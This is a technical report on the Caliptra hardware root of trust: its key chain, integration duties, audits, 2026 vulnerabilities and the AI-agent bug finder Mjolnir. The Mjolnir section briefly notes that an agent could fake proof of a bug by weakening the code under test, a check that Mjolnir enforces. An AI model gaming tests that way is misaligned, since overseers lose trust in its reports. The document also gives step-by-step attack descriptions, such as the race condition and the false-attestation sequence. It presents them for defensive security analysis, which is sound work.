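### From a secret in the fuses to a signed report

During manufacture, the chipmaker burns a random 512-bit seed into each chip's fuses in encrypted form. Only Caliptra's hardware should have the key that decrypts it, called the obfuscation key. At power-on, the hardware decrypts the seed, derives the chip's first identity key from it, and immediately erases the decrypted seed.

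Caliptra then derives a chain of keys, each of which signs the certificate for the next:

| Key | What it depends on | What signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity (IDevID) | The chip's secret | The chipmaker's certificate authority, at the factory |
| Local device identity (LDevID) | The same secret, plus random bits that the owner can add | The IDevID key |
| First-stage key | All of the above, plus the first stage of Caliptra's firmware and the chip's security state | The LDevID key |
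| Runtime key | All of the above, plus Caliptra's main firmware | The first-stage key |

The IDevID never changes, but the owner can change the LDevID by burning random bits into spare fuses after delivery. This protects the owner if someone copied the chip's secret before it arrived, because the thief would not know the new bits.

The last two keys depend on software. In simplified form, Caliptra calculates two secrets:

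c₁ = HMAC(c₀, h(f) ‖ s)

c₂ = HMAC(c₁, h(r))

Here c₀ is the secret used to derive the LDevID, f is the first stage of the firmware and r is the main firmware. The value s records the security state, including whether debugging is on. Caliptra derives the first-stage key from c₁ and the runtime key from c₂.

Suppose an attacker replaces r with r′ and gets r′ past the signature check, perhaps with a voltage glitch. Then c₂ changes, and so does the runtime key. The certificate for the new key contains h(r′), so a verifier can see that unfamiliar firmware is running. The attacker's firmware can't calculate the original key, because the first stage doesn't pass on c₁. By contrast, a glitch on AMD's SEV-SNP chips exposed the keys for every firmware version.

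Caliptra also limits what its own firmware can do. Slides from the 2023 chip-design conference Hot Chips describe a hardware "key vault" that holds the private keys. Firmware, including the ROM code, gets only handles that identify the keys to the hardware. Measurements go into registers that firmware can only extend, as in a TPM. Firmware can request a signed copy of these registers, but the hardware selects the key and reads the values itself. A firmware bug should therefore not be enough to extract a key or sign false register values.

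The measurements come from other parts of the chip. CHIPS Alliance's specification for Caliptra 2.1 lists "SoC sends manipulated measurements to Caliptra" in its table of attacks (the SoC, or system on a chip, is the surrounding chip). The table gives no mitigation for this attack, though it gives one for almost every other.

Caliptra builds on the Trusted Computing Group's specifications rather than replacing them. Its chain of keys follows the group's DICE specifications, as does its service for deriving further keys for other parts of the chip. Caliptra is therefore one implementation of a shared specification. A chipmaker outside the project could write its own implementation of DICE, and a verifier could check certificates from that maker's chips and from Caliptra chips with much the same software. The verifier would need other evidence to learn which chips contained Caliptra. Caliptra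 can also work alongside a TPM, for example by proving a processor's identity to a separate TPM chip.

### Passive mode and subsystem mode

Version 1.0, from early 2024, supported only what the project now calls passive mode. In this mode, the chipmaker's own security processor controls how the chip starts:

1. The chip's ROM and Caliptra's ROM start running at about the same time.
2. The chip's ROM fetches Caliptra's firmware and passes it to Caliptra's ROM, which checks, measures and starts it.
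3. The chip's own firmware starts in stages. Each stage checks and measures the next, and deposits the hash in Caliptra before running it.

Caliptra's ROM can store at most eight measurements before the main firmware takes over. If a chip needs more, it must switch off attestation until the next full restart. Caliptra does not control what runs, apart from its own firmware. It records what the chip reports and signs the record.

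Version 2.0, from 2025, added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip. The subsystem includes a second processor, called the manufacturer control unit, which runs firmware specific to the chip. It also includes common circuits for controlling the fuses and for managing the chip's life cycle, from manufacture to use. The chip starts as follows:

1. A component on the motherboard sends Caliptra's firmware, which Caliptra's ROM checks, measures and starts.
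2. The component sends a manifest for the chip's other firmware. Caliptra checks and measures this too.
3. The component sends the control unit's firmware. Caliptra authorises it and only then lets the control unit run it.
4. The control unit fetches the remaining firmware and asks Caliptra to authorise each piece.

Subsystem mode therefore gives a verifier stronger evidence, because Caliptra itself determines whether the control unit's firmware may run. Subsystem mode still depends on the chipmaker in two ways. The control unit's own ROM must report any sensitive code or settings it loads before Caliptra's firmware is running, and the control unit's firmware must submit every later piece to Caliptra, as step 4 requires. The project supplies a development kit with a reference ROM and a small operating system, and CHIPS Alliance planned in 2025 to have the kit audited. Chipmakers will still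 write much of this firmware themselves.

A chip can contain Caliptra in either mode, so a rule that required "Caliptra" without specifying the mode would allow chips with quite different protection.

Version 2.0 also added a second signature to each certificate, using ML-DSA, to make the certificates resistant to quantum computers. In October 2025, CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL for version 2.1, which adds ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way to agree on a shared secret, with countermeasures against leaks. The other main addition, L.O.C.K., is optional for chipmakers and manages the encryption keys of storage drives. Microsoft developed it with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

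### What the chipmaker supplies

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* lists 71 requirements for integrators, the chipmakers that build Caliptra into their own chips. Many concern parts that Caliptra needs but does not include, and a mistake in one of these parts can undo the protection the shared design provides.

For example, the safety of the chip's secret depends on the obfuscation key. Chipmakers normally wire one 256-bit key into the design just before sending it to the factory, so every chip of that model has the same key. Anyone who learned it could decrypt the seed of any chip whose fuses they could read, then calculate the chip's private keys and forge its reports in ordinary software. The key might leak from the chipmaker's files or through the scan chain, a test circuit that reads out a chip's internal state. The specification tells integrators to keep the key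 out of the scan chain. The factory might also be able to work out the key from the layout. A chipmaker can avoid a shared key by using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing variations into a different value for each chip.

Besides the seed, the fuses hold the data that Caliptra uses to check who signed its firmware and whether the version is recent enough. If a factory burned the same seed into two chips, both would have the same identity, and an operator could pass off one chip's reports as the other's. In passive mode, the surrounding chip copies the fuse values into Caliptra. Only ROM code or fixed circuitry may do this, because malware in updatable firmware could otherwise supply false values. Integrators must also block debug access to the fuses in finished products.

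A verifier relies on the certificate that the chipmaker issues for each IDevID. If an intruder on the production line submitted a different key for signing, they would receive a genuine certificate for a key that is not in any chip. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 alone does not fully prevent this. In version 2.0, Caliptra authenticates its certificate request with another secret key, which the chipmaker also wires into the design and must protect.

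The owner's extra fuse bits are less useful to a treaty body than to an ordinary buyer. They protect an honest owner against a thief in the supply chain, but under a treaty the owner may be the one trying to cheat. The treaty body would have to supervise the registration of each new LDevID, or the owner could register a key it made itself.

Caliptra also needs random numbers. It contains the digital part of a random number generator, but the chipmaker supplies the physical noise source because that depends on the manufacturing process. The ROM uses random numbers in its defences against glitches, and in subsystem mode the chip can use them to generate its own seed. A poor noise source could weaken those defences or, in the worst case, make seeds guessable.

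Caliptra tests the noise as it arrives, but the integrator has to set the limits. The specification gives an example in which each bit of noise contains only half a bit of randomness. The more common value can then appear up to 1/√2 of the time, or about 1,448 times in a sample of 2,048 bits. Chance will sometimes push the count higher, so the specification's formula sets the limit at 1,591, which a working source should exceed only about once in 2⁴⁰ tests. If the limit is too low, the chip discards good noise and may fail to start, while a limit that is too high can let a faulty source pass. The specification provides default limits but strongly recommends against using them, so integrators have to measure the noise on their own silicon.

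A chipmaker can instead supply finished random numbers from a generator elsewhere on the chip. CHIPS Alliance warns that the current hardware can't give the same security guarantees in that case and strongly advises using the internal generator if protection against glitches matters.

The chipmaker also provides the memory blocks, since every factory has its own. Caliptra's firmware runs from memory outside the shared RTL, next to the chipmaker's circuits for testing and repairing that memory. If one of those circuits could write to the memory while Caliptra was running, it could change the firmware after the signature check. The specification allows repairs only during a full restart, before Caliptra starts, and requires the chip to fill the memory with zeros. The chipmaker also builds the shared ROM contents into its own ROM block, and nothing beneath the ROM would detect a wrong version.

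Other parts of the chip talk to Caliptra over a shared bus. Every request carries a number that identifies the sender, and Caliptra accepts commands and fuse values only from senders whose numbers are on the integrator's lists. Caliptra cannot check whether a number is genuine. If the chip's network controller could use the security processor's number, malware in it could submit false measurements to Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires a unique number for each sender and recommends locking the lists before any updatable firmware runs. The Fabricked attack on AMD's server chips shows that the internal routing of a large chip can be a weak point.

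Caliptra also depends on the chipmaker during debugging. It erases its secrets when the chip enters a debugging or scan mode, but the chipmaker's circuitry has to signal the change. Before a scan, the signal must last 5,000 clock cycles so that Caliptra can finish erasing its secrets. The chipmaker also runs the service that signs permissions to unlock debugging, and NIST's *CVE-2026-11836 Detail* describes a flaw that someone with access to this service could exploit.

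Physical protection may differ most between makers. Caliptra's threat model includes physical attacks that leave the chip's package closed, such as voltage glitches and power measurements, but not attacks that open it. The specification strongly recommends countermeasures to the attacks in scope but does not require them, and it leaves the physical design to the integrator. For example, the chip must generate Caliptra's clock signal internally, but protection against clock glitches is only recommended. Two chips could therefore contain the same Caliptra RTL even if one had good glitch detectors and the other had none.

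The last major dependence is on the chip's other firmware. The chipmaker must measure all code and settings that can change, but it decides which ones those are and explains the decision in a written statement. For a treaty on AI, the relevant firmware might control an accelerator's memory or its links to other accelerators. If the chipmaker forgot to measure that firmware, or wrongly classed it as fixed, Caliptra would sign an accurate but incomplete report.

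### From published RTL to a finished chip

The as-is rule has exceptions, because some parts of a circuit depend on the factory. The integration specification lists seven RTL files that chipmakers may need to change. Two contain settings, and the others contain small components that the chipmaker replaces with its factory's versions, such as circuits that pass signals between clocks. Chipmakers must also replace seven generic building blocks, including simple logic gates. An inspector comparing a chipmaker's files with the published ones would therefore expect differences, and would have to check that each one was permitted and correct.

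Design tools then convert the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. These tools also shrink circuits, which can remove security features. Suppose Caliptra performs a check twice, with results p and q, and continues only if both pass. In normal operation p and q are always equal, so a tool can replace "p and q" with p alone. The circuit still works the same in normal operation, but an attacker who glitches it now has to defeat only one check.

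To prevent this, the RTL tags the names of the gates that must stay. Chipmakers must set their tools to allow resizing these gates but not removing them. They must then run an equivalence check, which compares the netlist with the RTL. Removing the second check does not change the circuit's normal output, so an equivalence test alone might miss it. CHIPS Alliance asks integrators to confirm specifically that no countermeasure has disappeared. It also lists design-tool warnings they need to investigate, including some about circuits that hide secret values from anyone measuring the chip's power consumption.

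The finished chip is still two steps away from the netlist:

| Step | What could go wrong | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Published RTL to the chipmaker's RTL | A forbidden change or a wrong setting | Compare the files |
| Chipmaker's RTL to netlist | A tool removes a countermeasure | Equivalence check and simulation of the gates |
| Netlist to layout | A wiring error or a late alteration | Compare the layout with the netlist by software |
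| Layout to silicon | Someone alters the layout before or at the factory | Inspect sample chips under a microscope |

Outsiders can read the published RTL, but the checks in the first three rows need files that chipmakers keep confidential. The obfuscation key makes access even more sensitive. Chipmakers insert it as a late change to the design, so an auditor with the final netlist could probably read the key used in every chip of that model. A chipmaker could give the auditor a version without the key, but then the auditor would not have checked the exact design that went to the factory. Chips that use a PUF avoid this problem.

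Caliptra's attestation reports contain hashes of firmware and settings, but no measurement of the circuit itself. If a chipmaker left out a countermeasure and still issued a valid certificate, the chip's reports would look the same as those from a correct chip. A verifier therefore has to trust the chipmaker, or an auditor with access to its files, to confirm that a particular product contains the published design.

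### The trademark audit and S.A.F.E. reviews

Caliptra's open-source licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone modify the code and sell the result, so the project can't use it to enforce the as-is rule. But the project does control the Caliptra trademark. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a manufacturer has to complete a trademark audit before it can claim that a product uses Caliptra. The four founders, who also vote on major technical questions, set the terms for licensing the trademark.

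The project's checklist for these audits, the *Caliptra Checklist and Evaluation Methodology*, covers more than the RTL. In a brief for chipmakers, the security company Thales quotes a requirement that IDevID certificates, and the certificates of the authorities that issue them, follow set formats and cryptographic standards. An audit therefore has to consider how the chipmaker runs its factory as well as what it designed.

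For 47 of the 71 requirements in the integration specification, the only evidence required is a "statement of conformance", in which the chipmaker declares that it has complied. Five, all concerning fuses, require a test on finished silicon. Two require a report from the design tools, and one requires simulations of the netlist. To go beyond the chipmaker's declarations, an auditor would need at least the integrated RTL, the netlist and the equivalence reports. These would show whether the design process preserved the shared block and how the chipmaker connected it, but not whether the factory burned a different seed into every chip.

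Many chipmakers combine the trademark audit with a review under OCP's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, known as S.A.F.E. A review has one of three scopes, as the audit company Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* page describes:

- Scope 1 covers attacks from outside the chip, for example through external memory or debugging ports.
- Scope 2 adds attacks by one part of the device on another.
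- Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as glitching and measuring power consumption.

A bus on which one block can impersonate another falls under Scope 2, and missing glitch detectors fall under Scope 3. Two products could each have a S.A.F.E. report even if reviewers had tested only one of them against the attack that defeated AMD's firmware TPM. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe a recent review in which their company, NCC Group, tried to bypass a chip's secure boot by injecting faults and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

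A device maker gives the reviewers its technical documents and access to its engineers. If the reviewers think this isn't enough for a full assessment, they can refuse to issue a public report. Otherwise they send the maker a detailed private report, and usually retest after the maker fixes the problems. They then write a short-form report if the maker asks for one.

A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page calls a device "approved" once the reviewers have submitted their report, even if the report lists open problems, so a buyer has to read the report instead of relying on the logo. OCP has separate minimum requirements, called S.O.L.I.D., but device makers declare their own compliance and the reviewers check those declarations.

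The maker also decides whether anyone else sees the results. As Kondziela and colleagues explain, reviewers publish nothing without an explicit request. A maker that wants to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement must publish the short-form report, which applies to one combination of product and firmware. If it dislikes the findings, it can keep them private and forgo the endorsement. Published reports may therefore give too favourable a picture of the industry. A treaty body could avoid this by requiring every maker to have a Scope 3 review and submit the detailed report, whatever the findings.

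The shared code has had S.A.F.E. audits of its own, and NCC Group published its 2023 report on the firmware. Every integrator benefits from those audits, but the audits can't cover fuses, noise sources or bus permissions that a chipmaker designs afterward.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

The project's introduction on the CHIPS Alliance site lists GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI accelerators) among the chips Caliptra is designed for, but that does not mean either kind of chip contains it yet.

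The public evidence up to late 2026 is as follows:

| Company | What it has promised or released | Status for AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Caliptra in its own cloud chips | Commitment, with no model named |
| Microsoft | Caliptra in its own cloud chips | Commitment, with no model named |
| AMD | Caliptra in its server chips | Commitment, with no accelerator named |
| Nvidia | Co-founder of the project | No product commitment in the specification |
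| Axiado | A server control chip with Caliptra | On sale, but not an accelerator |
| Rambus | A security block that works with Caliptra | A design for chipmakers to use, not a finished chip |

The first three entries come from the specification, which calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for these companies' chips, meaning that the companies plan to include it. Google and Microsoft both design AI accelerators, so the commitments may well cover some of these, but do not confirm that any particular accelerator contains Caliptra.

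Nvidia's position matters most for AI because it sells so many of the accelerators. Nvidia is a founder of Caliptra, but that does not show that it uses Caliptra in its accelerators. After the release of version 2.1, ABI Research reported that cloud companies were increasingly embedding Caliptra.

None of this confirms that any AI accelerator on sale by late 2026 contains Caliptra. Cloud companies rarely publish the internal details of chips they build for their own data centres, so some accelerators may already contain it. But a government that required Caliptra could not yet be confident that the main suppliers had compliant products.

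Axiado's AX2000 and AX3000 chips, which control and protect servers, are the clearest example of a product on sale that includes Caliptra. In a demonstration, Axiado's own security subsystem handled communication with an AMD server and used Caliptra for identity and attestation. Customers can configure the chip to bypass Caliptra and have Axiado's subsystem take the measurements. A verifier therefore can't tell from the model number whether Caliptra produced a report, and has to check which certificates and keys the report depends on.

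Rambus, which licenses circuit designs to chipmakers, shows how much a supplier may add to an unmodified Caliptra core. In September 2026, it announced a version of its CryptoManager root of trust for use with Caliptra in data-centre and AI chips. Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs* explains that the Rambus block sits beside the core and manages its communication with the main processor and the rest of the chip. The block has its own processor, protected memory and cryptographic circuits. Rambus also promises protection against glitches and leaks, drivers, and support with security certification.

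This could help with many of the integrator's duties. A small chipmaker may have nobody who knows how to set bus permissions or detect glitches, and would probably make fewer mistakes with a specialist's design. If several chipmakers bought the same block, their chips would also have more in common than if they shared only Caliptra.

But the Rambus block sits between Caliptra and the parts of the chip that Caliptra reports on. If the block dropped or altered a measurement, Caliptra would sign an incorrect record, even though its own RTL was exactly as published. Inspectors would also have to examine the Rambus design, which would require Rambus's permission. A flaw in the block could affect every customer that used it, as the flaws in Infineon's library did.

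Rambus' *CryptoManager RT-6xx Root of Trust Family* offers another option, as it includes "emulation" of Caliptra's measurement functions. Software could use a chip with this feature much as it would use Caliptra, but the chip would not need to contain the shared RTL. For a verifier, this would be closer to the TPM model, in which separate implementations share a common interface.

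## Caliptra's vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2026

A chipmaker that builds Caliptra exactly as published also inherits its bugs. Many of those bugs are publicly documented, which is unusual for a root of trust. The public record includes a full audit report from 2023, five security advisories from 2026 and a source-code history that shows each correction. In November 2026, researchers published a test of how well AI can find such bugs.

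### The 2023 audit of the ROM and firmware

Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra before version 1.0 came out. Two consultants spent 30 person-days between 16 August and 14 September 2023 examining the ROM, the first stage of the firmware and the main firmware, as Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues report in *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023). The RTL was outside the scope, although the auditors consulted it and briefly checked the signature circuit for common mistakes.

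Caliptra's code was public, but the latest draft of a specification it implements was private to members of the Trusted Computing Group. The specification covers the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a firmware service through which other parts of the chip derive their own keys. The auditors had to use an older version, so they couldn't compare the code with the current requirements.

The audit produced 26 findings. The auditors rated two as high risk, five as medium and six as low, and listed the other 13 for information only. Eleven of the 26 were in the DPE service.

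### A race in the ROM's signature check

One of the high-risk flaws could have let an attacker run unsigned firmware. The ROM has to hash each part of a firmware image and compare the result with a signed value. It hashed them with a circuit it shared with the surrounding chip, with a lock to prevent both from using the circuit at once. The ROM read one register to check whether the lock was taken, then a second to check whether the surrounding chip held it. If the second register showed that the surrounding chip did not hold the lock, the ROM treated the lock as its own.

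The two reads happened at different moments, and a malicious component elsewhere on the chip could exploit the gap:

1. The component takes the lock before the ROM's first read.
2. It releases the lock before the second read, so the ROM proceeds as if it held the lock.
3. It takes the lock again and has the circuit hash a genuine signed image.
4. The ROM reads that hash, finds that it matches the signed value, and runs the malicious image it received earlier.

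The developers changed the ROM to use a separate hashing circuit that the rest of the chip can't reach. This took only an edit to the source code because version 1.0 was still months away.

### Flaws in the key service and the glitch defences

The other high-risk flaw was in the DPE service, which keeps a tree of entries, one for each piece of software that needs keys. Adding an entry could change a setting in its parent, which changed the keys of other entries below that parent. A chip could then sign a report with one key but supply the certificate for another, so a verifier would reject an accurate report.

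A medium-risk flaw in the same tree could help an attacker. The service stored the entries in a table with 24 slots. When it deleted an entry, it left the links from related entries in place, and a different component's entry could later fill the slot. Caliptra might then certify that a piece of software descended from an unrelated one.

The timing leak was also in this service. Each caller identifies its entry by a secret 16-byte handle. The code compared the submitted and stored handles byte by byte and stopped at the first difference, so a guess with more correct bytes at the start took slightly longer to fail. An attacker could therefore find the handle one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, instead of searching all 2¹²⁸ possible handles. Unlike the leaks in *TPM-FAIL*, this one did not expose a signing key. A stolen handle let the attacker impersonate only components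 with the same access label. The developers replaced the comparison with a constant-time one.

Caliptra's defence against glitches was software that counted function calls and inserted random delays. Developers had to mark each function that needed it, and they had missed some, including the check that prevents a return to old firmware. Only the ROM used the defence, which did not protect values as the processor read them from memory or fuses.

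The auditors found a subtler problem by reading the compiled machine code. To resist glitches, the ROM read some important values twice, and the source code appeared to put a random delay between the reads. In the compiled program, both reads came before the delay, a fixed number of clock cycles apart. An attacker who could glitch the first read would know exactly when to glitch the second. The developers added another delay and comparison, but Kisliakov and colleagues compare this kind of software defence to "whack-a-mole" and recommend hardware sensors.

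The audit was more favourable about memory errors of the kind that Quarkslab found in the TPM reference code. That code is in C, whereas Caliptra's firmware is in Rust, a language that prevents most such errors. The auditors found one low-risk case, in a log of 1,024 bytes with 60-byte entries. The code checked only where a new entry would start. Seventeen entries fill 1,020 bytes, so an eighteenth would pass the check and run 56 bytes into the next log. Rust lets programmers switch off its protection in blocks marked "unsafe", and Caliptra had hundreds of these, too many for the auditors to read in the time they had.

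While checking the corrections during the week of 9 October, NCC Group found the problem with the delays. According to the report's summary, the developers had correctly fixed everything by 13 October. The detailed list marks 25 findings as fixed and one informational finding as "Risk Accepted".

The auditors also criticised what the project now calls passive mode, because in that mode Caliptra can't verify the component that loads its firmware. They urged the project to let Caliptra load its own firmware. Subsystem mode later partly addressed this criticism, but it also introduced new code and new flaws.

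### The five advisories of 2026

The Caliptra project published five advisories between June and August 2026. Four concern subsystem mode or the control unit that comes with it.

| CVE | Flaw | Component and affected versions | Severity out of 10 | Can an update repair existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | An update can bypass the check on the control unit's firmware | Main firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 7.2 (high) | Yes |
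| CVE-2026-6458 | An authentication code leaves out part of the encrypted data | Main firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 5.1 (medium) | Yes |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Three commands accept unchecked memory addresses | Main firmware 2.1.0 | 6.8 (medium) | Yes |
| CVE-2026-11835 | Firmware can change between verification and loading | ROM 2.1.0–2.1.1 | 5.6 (medium) | No |
| CVE-2026-11836 | A debugging permit for one chip works on another | ROM 2.0.0–2.0.2 and 2.1.0–2.1.1; firmware 2.0.0–2.0.1 and 2.1.0 | 1.8 (low) | Only the firmware part |

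The Caliptra project assigned the severity scores itself. It is authorized to issue CVE numbers for its own code, according to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025).

CVE-2026-5818 affects firmware updates that take effect without a restart. Caliptra is supposed to verify the control unit's new firmware before the unit runs it, but the code misread the result of a function call, so an attacker could bypass the check. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) credits the discovery to Nvidia's offensive security team, which also found CVE-2026-6458. Versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 fix the flaw.

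CVE-2026-6458 is a mistake in AES-GCM, a method that encrypts data and computes a tag to reveal tampering. To compute the tag, the chip starts from x₀ = 0 and works through the encrypted blocks c₁, c₂ and so on:

xᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ cᵢ) · H

Here ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, H is a value derived from the key, and the dot is a special kind of multiplication. The last x determines the tag. Software can send a long message in several batches, and Caliptra has to save x after each one. NVD's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) explains that the firmware failed to do this after the first batch if the message had no unencrypted part to authenticate. If the first batch of such a message contains c₁ and c₂ and the second contains c₃ and c₄, the tag depends only on c₃ and c₄, so an attacker can alter c₁ and c₂ without changing it. Comparing Caliptra's tags with those from a correct implementation would have exposed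 the mistake if the test had covered this case.

The effect of CVE-2026-7328 varies between chips even though the code is the same. Callers without the required privilege could send commands containing any memory address. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, says this could make Caliptra stop working and that any further effect depends on how Caliptra is integrated. On a chip that strictly limits which memory Caliptra can reach, there might be no further damage. MacDonald and colleagues warn that the flaw could otherwise give an attacker access to arbitrary memory.

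Caliptra failed to check that a signed permit named the right chip, a flaw (CVE-2026-11836) that someone with access to the chipmaker's debugging service could exploit. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), the attacker can't reuse an old permit, and the flaw affects only chips that already share a debugging authority.

Caliptra uses a security version number to stop attackers from reinstalling old firmware, and the project raises this number when it fixes a critical problem. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* page lists the number as 0 for the whole 2.1 series. If the June fixes left it at 0, the hardware would still accept version 2.1.0. A verifier could detect the old version from the firmware hash in Caliptra's certificates, but only if it explicitly rejected that hash.

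### CVE-2026-11835 and false attestation

CVE-2026-11835 matters most for attestation because it lets the firmware that Caliptra runs differ from the firmware it reports. It is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which someone changes data after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

The flaw affects the restart in which Caliptra installs new firmware. In subsystem mode, the new image waits in memory outside Caliptra, and the ROM receives its address. The ROM should have accepted only the staging area that the chip's settings specify, but it accepted any address. From the description in NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an attack would go roughly as follows, with r for the signed firmware and r′ for the attacker's:

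1. Malicious firmware on the control unit places r in memory that it can still write to, and gives the ROM that address.
2. The ROM checks the signature on r and records its hash, h(r).
3. The control unit overwrites r with r′.
4. The ROM copies r′ into Caliptra's own memory and runs it.
5. Caliptra's attestation reports contain h(r).

A verifier that receives such a report sees a valid signature and the hash of approved firmware. Caliptra's chain of keys can expose the replacement only if Caliptra hashes the same bytes that it runs. If it derives the runtime key from the recorded h(r), as seems likely, r′ also receives r's key.

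A program can prevent this kind of attack by copying the data to memory that nobody else can change and then checking the copy. Caliptra's command mailbox already did something similar in 2023, and Kisliakov and colleagues praised it for that. Version 2.1 reduced the mailbox to 16 kilobytes in subsystem mode, which is probably too small to hold a firmware image. This may explain why the flaw appears in the 2.1 ROM but not in the 2.0 ROM.

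The attacker must first take over the control unit's firmware, which Caliptra verifies. CVE-2026-5818 might have let the attacker bypass that verification in firmware 2.1.0, so the two flaws may have been more dangerous together than their separate scores suggest. Owners can fix CVE-2026-5818 with an update, but the other flaw remains in the ROM, where anyone who later finds another way to take over the control unit can exploit it.

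The medium score also leaves out the consequence that would matter most to a treaty body, a remote verifier accepting a false report, because its underlying ratings include no harm to any system other than the vulnerable one.

### Whether the affected ROM reached silicon

Nobody has said publicly whether any manufactured chip contains ROM 2.1.0 or 2.1.1. The advisory records identify Caliptra's code as the affected product and don't list the chips built from it.

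There were probably not many affected chips by August 2026, though there may have been some. CHIPS Alliance announced the 2.1 RTL in October 2025. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists affected builds dated from 7 February to 19 March 2026, and the advisory followed on 4 August. A factory typically needs several months to make a complex chip. A company that sent its design off in February or March could have had early samples by August, and may have been able to correct the ROM before volume production. Microsoft has reported broad adoption of Caliptra since version 1.0, but chips with the 1.0 or 2.0 ROM do not have this flaw.

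The public databases differ on which version is safe. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) reproduces the project's record, which lists 2.1.2 as unaffected. OSV's entry describes 2.1.1 as affected, but its version data mark 2.1.1 as fixed. A buyer whose software relied on the version data could accept a vulnerable ROM. To be certain, a government would have to ask each integrator which ROM it had sent to the factory.

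Chips that don't use a shared design can also have mistakes in ROM. In June 2026, Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026) disclosed that the ROM in four of the company's chip lines may accept an invalid signature, which lets an attacker who can replace the firmware in flash memory bypass secure boot. Espressif could name the affected lines because it makes both the chips and the ROM. Caliptra's developers can name only the affected versions of the code, so each integrator has to tell its own customers which chips are affected.

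### How Mjolnir looks for bugs

MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir, a set of AI agents that look for flaws in roots of trust, because ordinary tools miss many such flaws. Automated tools often find bugs by detecting crashes, but a missing privilege check doesn't cause a crash. Glitch defences can also look like mistakes. OpenTitan, for example, represents true and false as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. These differ in eight binary digits, so a glitch that flips one digit can't turn false into true. An agent that doesn't know this may report the odd values as a bug, or fail to notice where such a defence is missing.

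Every agent therefore receives a description of the project's threats in at most 90 lines. The search then runs in stages:

1. A "project expert" agent reads the documentation and summarises how the system starts, which inputs it trusts and which oddities are deliberate.
2. Separate auditor agents each read one source file and report possible flaws. They can search other files and put questions to the project expert.
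3. Another agent merges duplicate reports.
4. A sceptical reviewer agent tries to refute each remaining report from the source code.
5. A further agent writes a test that triggers the flaw and runs it with the project's own simulators and testing tools.
6. The reviewer agent examines the test and its result.

In the fifth stage, an agent could produce a false proof by weakening the code under test, so Mjolnir automatically rejects a test as proof if the agent changed anything other than test code. If a test fails, the report stays open unless the attempt shows why the flaw is harmless.

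Three open-source projects already use Mjolnir on proposed changes to their code. In four months, it checked more than 800 of them.

### Precision under blind labelling

The researchers scanned Caliptra's main firmware three times with each of three AI models. They also gave the same task to single agents without Mjolnir's stages. Caliptra maintainers then judged a sample of the reports without knowing which tool or model had produced them:

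| Tool and model | Open reports per scan | Judged reports that were real bugs | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mjolnir with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 24 of 24 | $180 |
| Mjolnir with Gemini 4 Argon | 22.7 | 10 of 12 | $31 |
| Mjolnir with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | $8 |
| Most precise single agent, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.7 | 11 of 14 | $3.50 |

Project knowledge accounts for much of the difference. Removing the threat description lowered Mjolnir's precision with Gemini 3.8 Flash from 100% to 76%, and removing the project expert instead lowered it to 80%.

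The 100% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the maintainers often disagreed about what counts as a bug. They agreed 51% of the time on the 56 reports that more than one of them judged. They scored −0.04 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One maintainer rejected 15 of the 56 reports and another rejected 32, mainly because the second gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own. The first also counted missing defences as bugs, as the researchers' definition does.

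The researchers settled the 26 disputes themselves, deciding in 20 of them that the bug was real. Six of Mjolnir's 24 successes with Gemini 3.8 Flash depended on those decisions. Without the disputed reports, Mjolnir scores 18 out of 18, against 82% for the best single agent. Mjolnir therefore still outperforms the single agents, but a stricter definition of a bug would lower its score.

### Recall on 34 known bugs

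Precision does not measure how many bugs a tool misses. To find that out, MacDonald and colleagues reviewed all 295 changes that developers made to Caliptra's core software between the release of firmware 2.1.0, in March 2026, and 27 October. They identified 34 security bugs in that release that developers fixed in April or later, after both Gemini models' training data ended. They then scanned the release once with each model.

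| Type of bug | Total | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a published CVE | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fixed without a CVE | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Extra hardening, such as erasing secrets after use | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 17 |

The best single agents found 7 and 12. An early Mjolnir prototype found one of the five CVEs, CVE-2026-7328, so that bug may be an easier test for the prototype's successor.

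When Mjolnir ran with Gemini 3.8 Flash, its auditor agents found 18 of the 34 bugs, but its reviewer agent was too sceptical and wrongly dismissed eight of them. One of the eight was CVE-2026-11835, the flaw that allowed false attestation, so a project that relied on this scan alone would have shipped the vulnerable ROM.

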